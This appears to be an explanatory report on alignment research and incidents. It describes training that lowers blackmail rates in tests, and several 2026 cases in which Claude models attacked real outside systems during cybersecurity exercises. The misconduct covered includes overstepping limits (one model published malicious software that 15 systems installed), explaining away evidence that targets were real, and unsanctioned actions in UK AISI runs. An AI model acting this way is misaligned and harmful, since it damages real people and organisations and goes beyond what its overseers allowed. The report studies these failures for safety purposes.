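Training on cases close to the test reduced misconduct on that test but did little for the model's conduct in a broader audit. About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more data to about 1 percent. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma achieved a similar result on the original test with a small fraction of the data, and the model did better on the audit.

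The stories left the blackmail rate at 19 percent, which is still high, although the researchers expect that more documents would lower it. They don't know which features of the stories mattered, and any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. It had learned about the character without fully adopting it, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

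### Real systems taken for simulations

A model can also mistake real events for invented ones. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. On that account, the models had acted on false information. By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

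The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps. It could recognise the signs, but during the run it usually explained them away or ignored the question of whether the systems were real.

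Anthropic then edited the record of the run and restarted the model from chosen points. At one point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11 percent of restarts, and clearer signs of a real system raised this to 88 percent. Yet it went beyond the test environment in about 45 percent of restarts with or without these signs. If a mistaken belief had been driving its actions, weakening the belief should have made them less common. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the planned action completely, but the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of those restarts.

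The model's own recent steps also affected its behavior. After a reminder to stay within the limits of the task, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum contributed to the biased reasoning. The momentum resembles an auto-suggestive delusion, although Anthropic did not test whether the model treated its own statements as evidence.

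The other incidents fit the original explanation to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model continued in most restarts.

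Anthropic also searched its training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

A separate incident provides a check, because the testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was at first unsure how far the agent had believed it was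 in a fictional test. In its written reasoning, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have taken the developers it targeted for part of the scenario.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a sincere mistake about what was real can't fully explain the attacks. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent behaviour.

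The targets in the replay really were simulated, which is an unavoidable weakness of the test. A model that called them simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad, and might have acted differently towards real people. But Mythos 5 had used the same kind of reasoning in the original incident, where the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a simulation.
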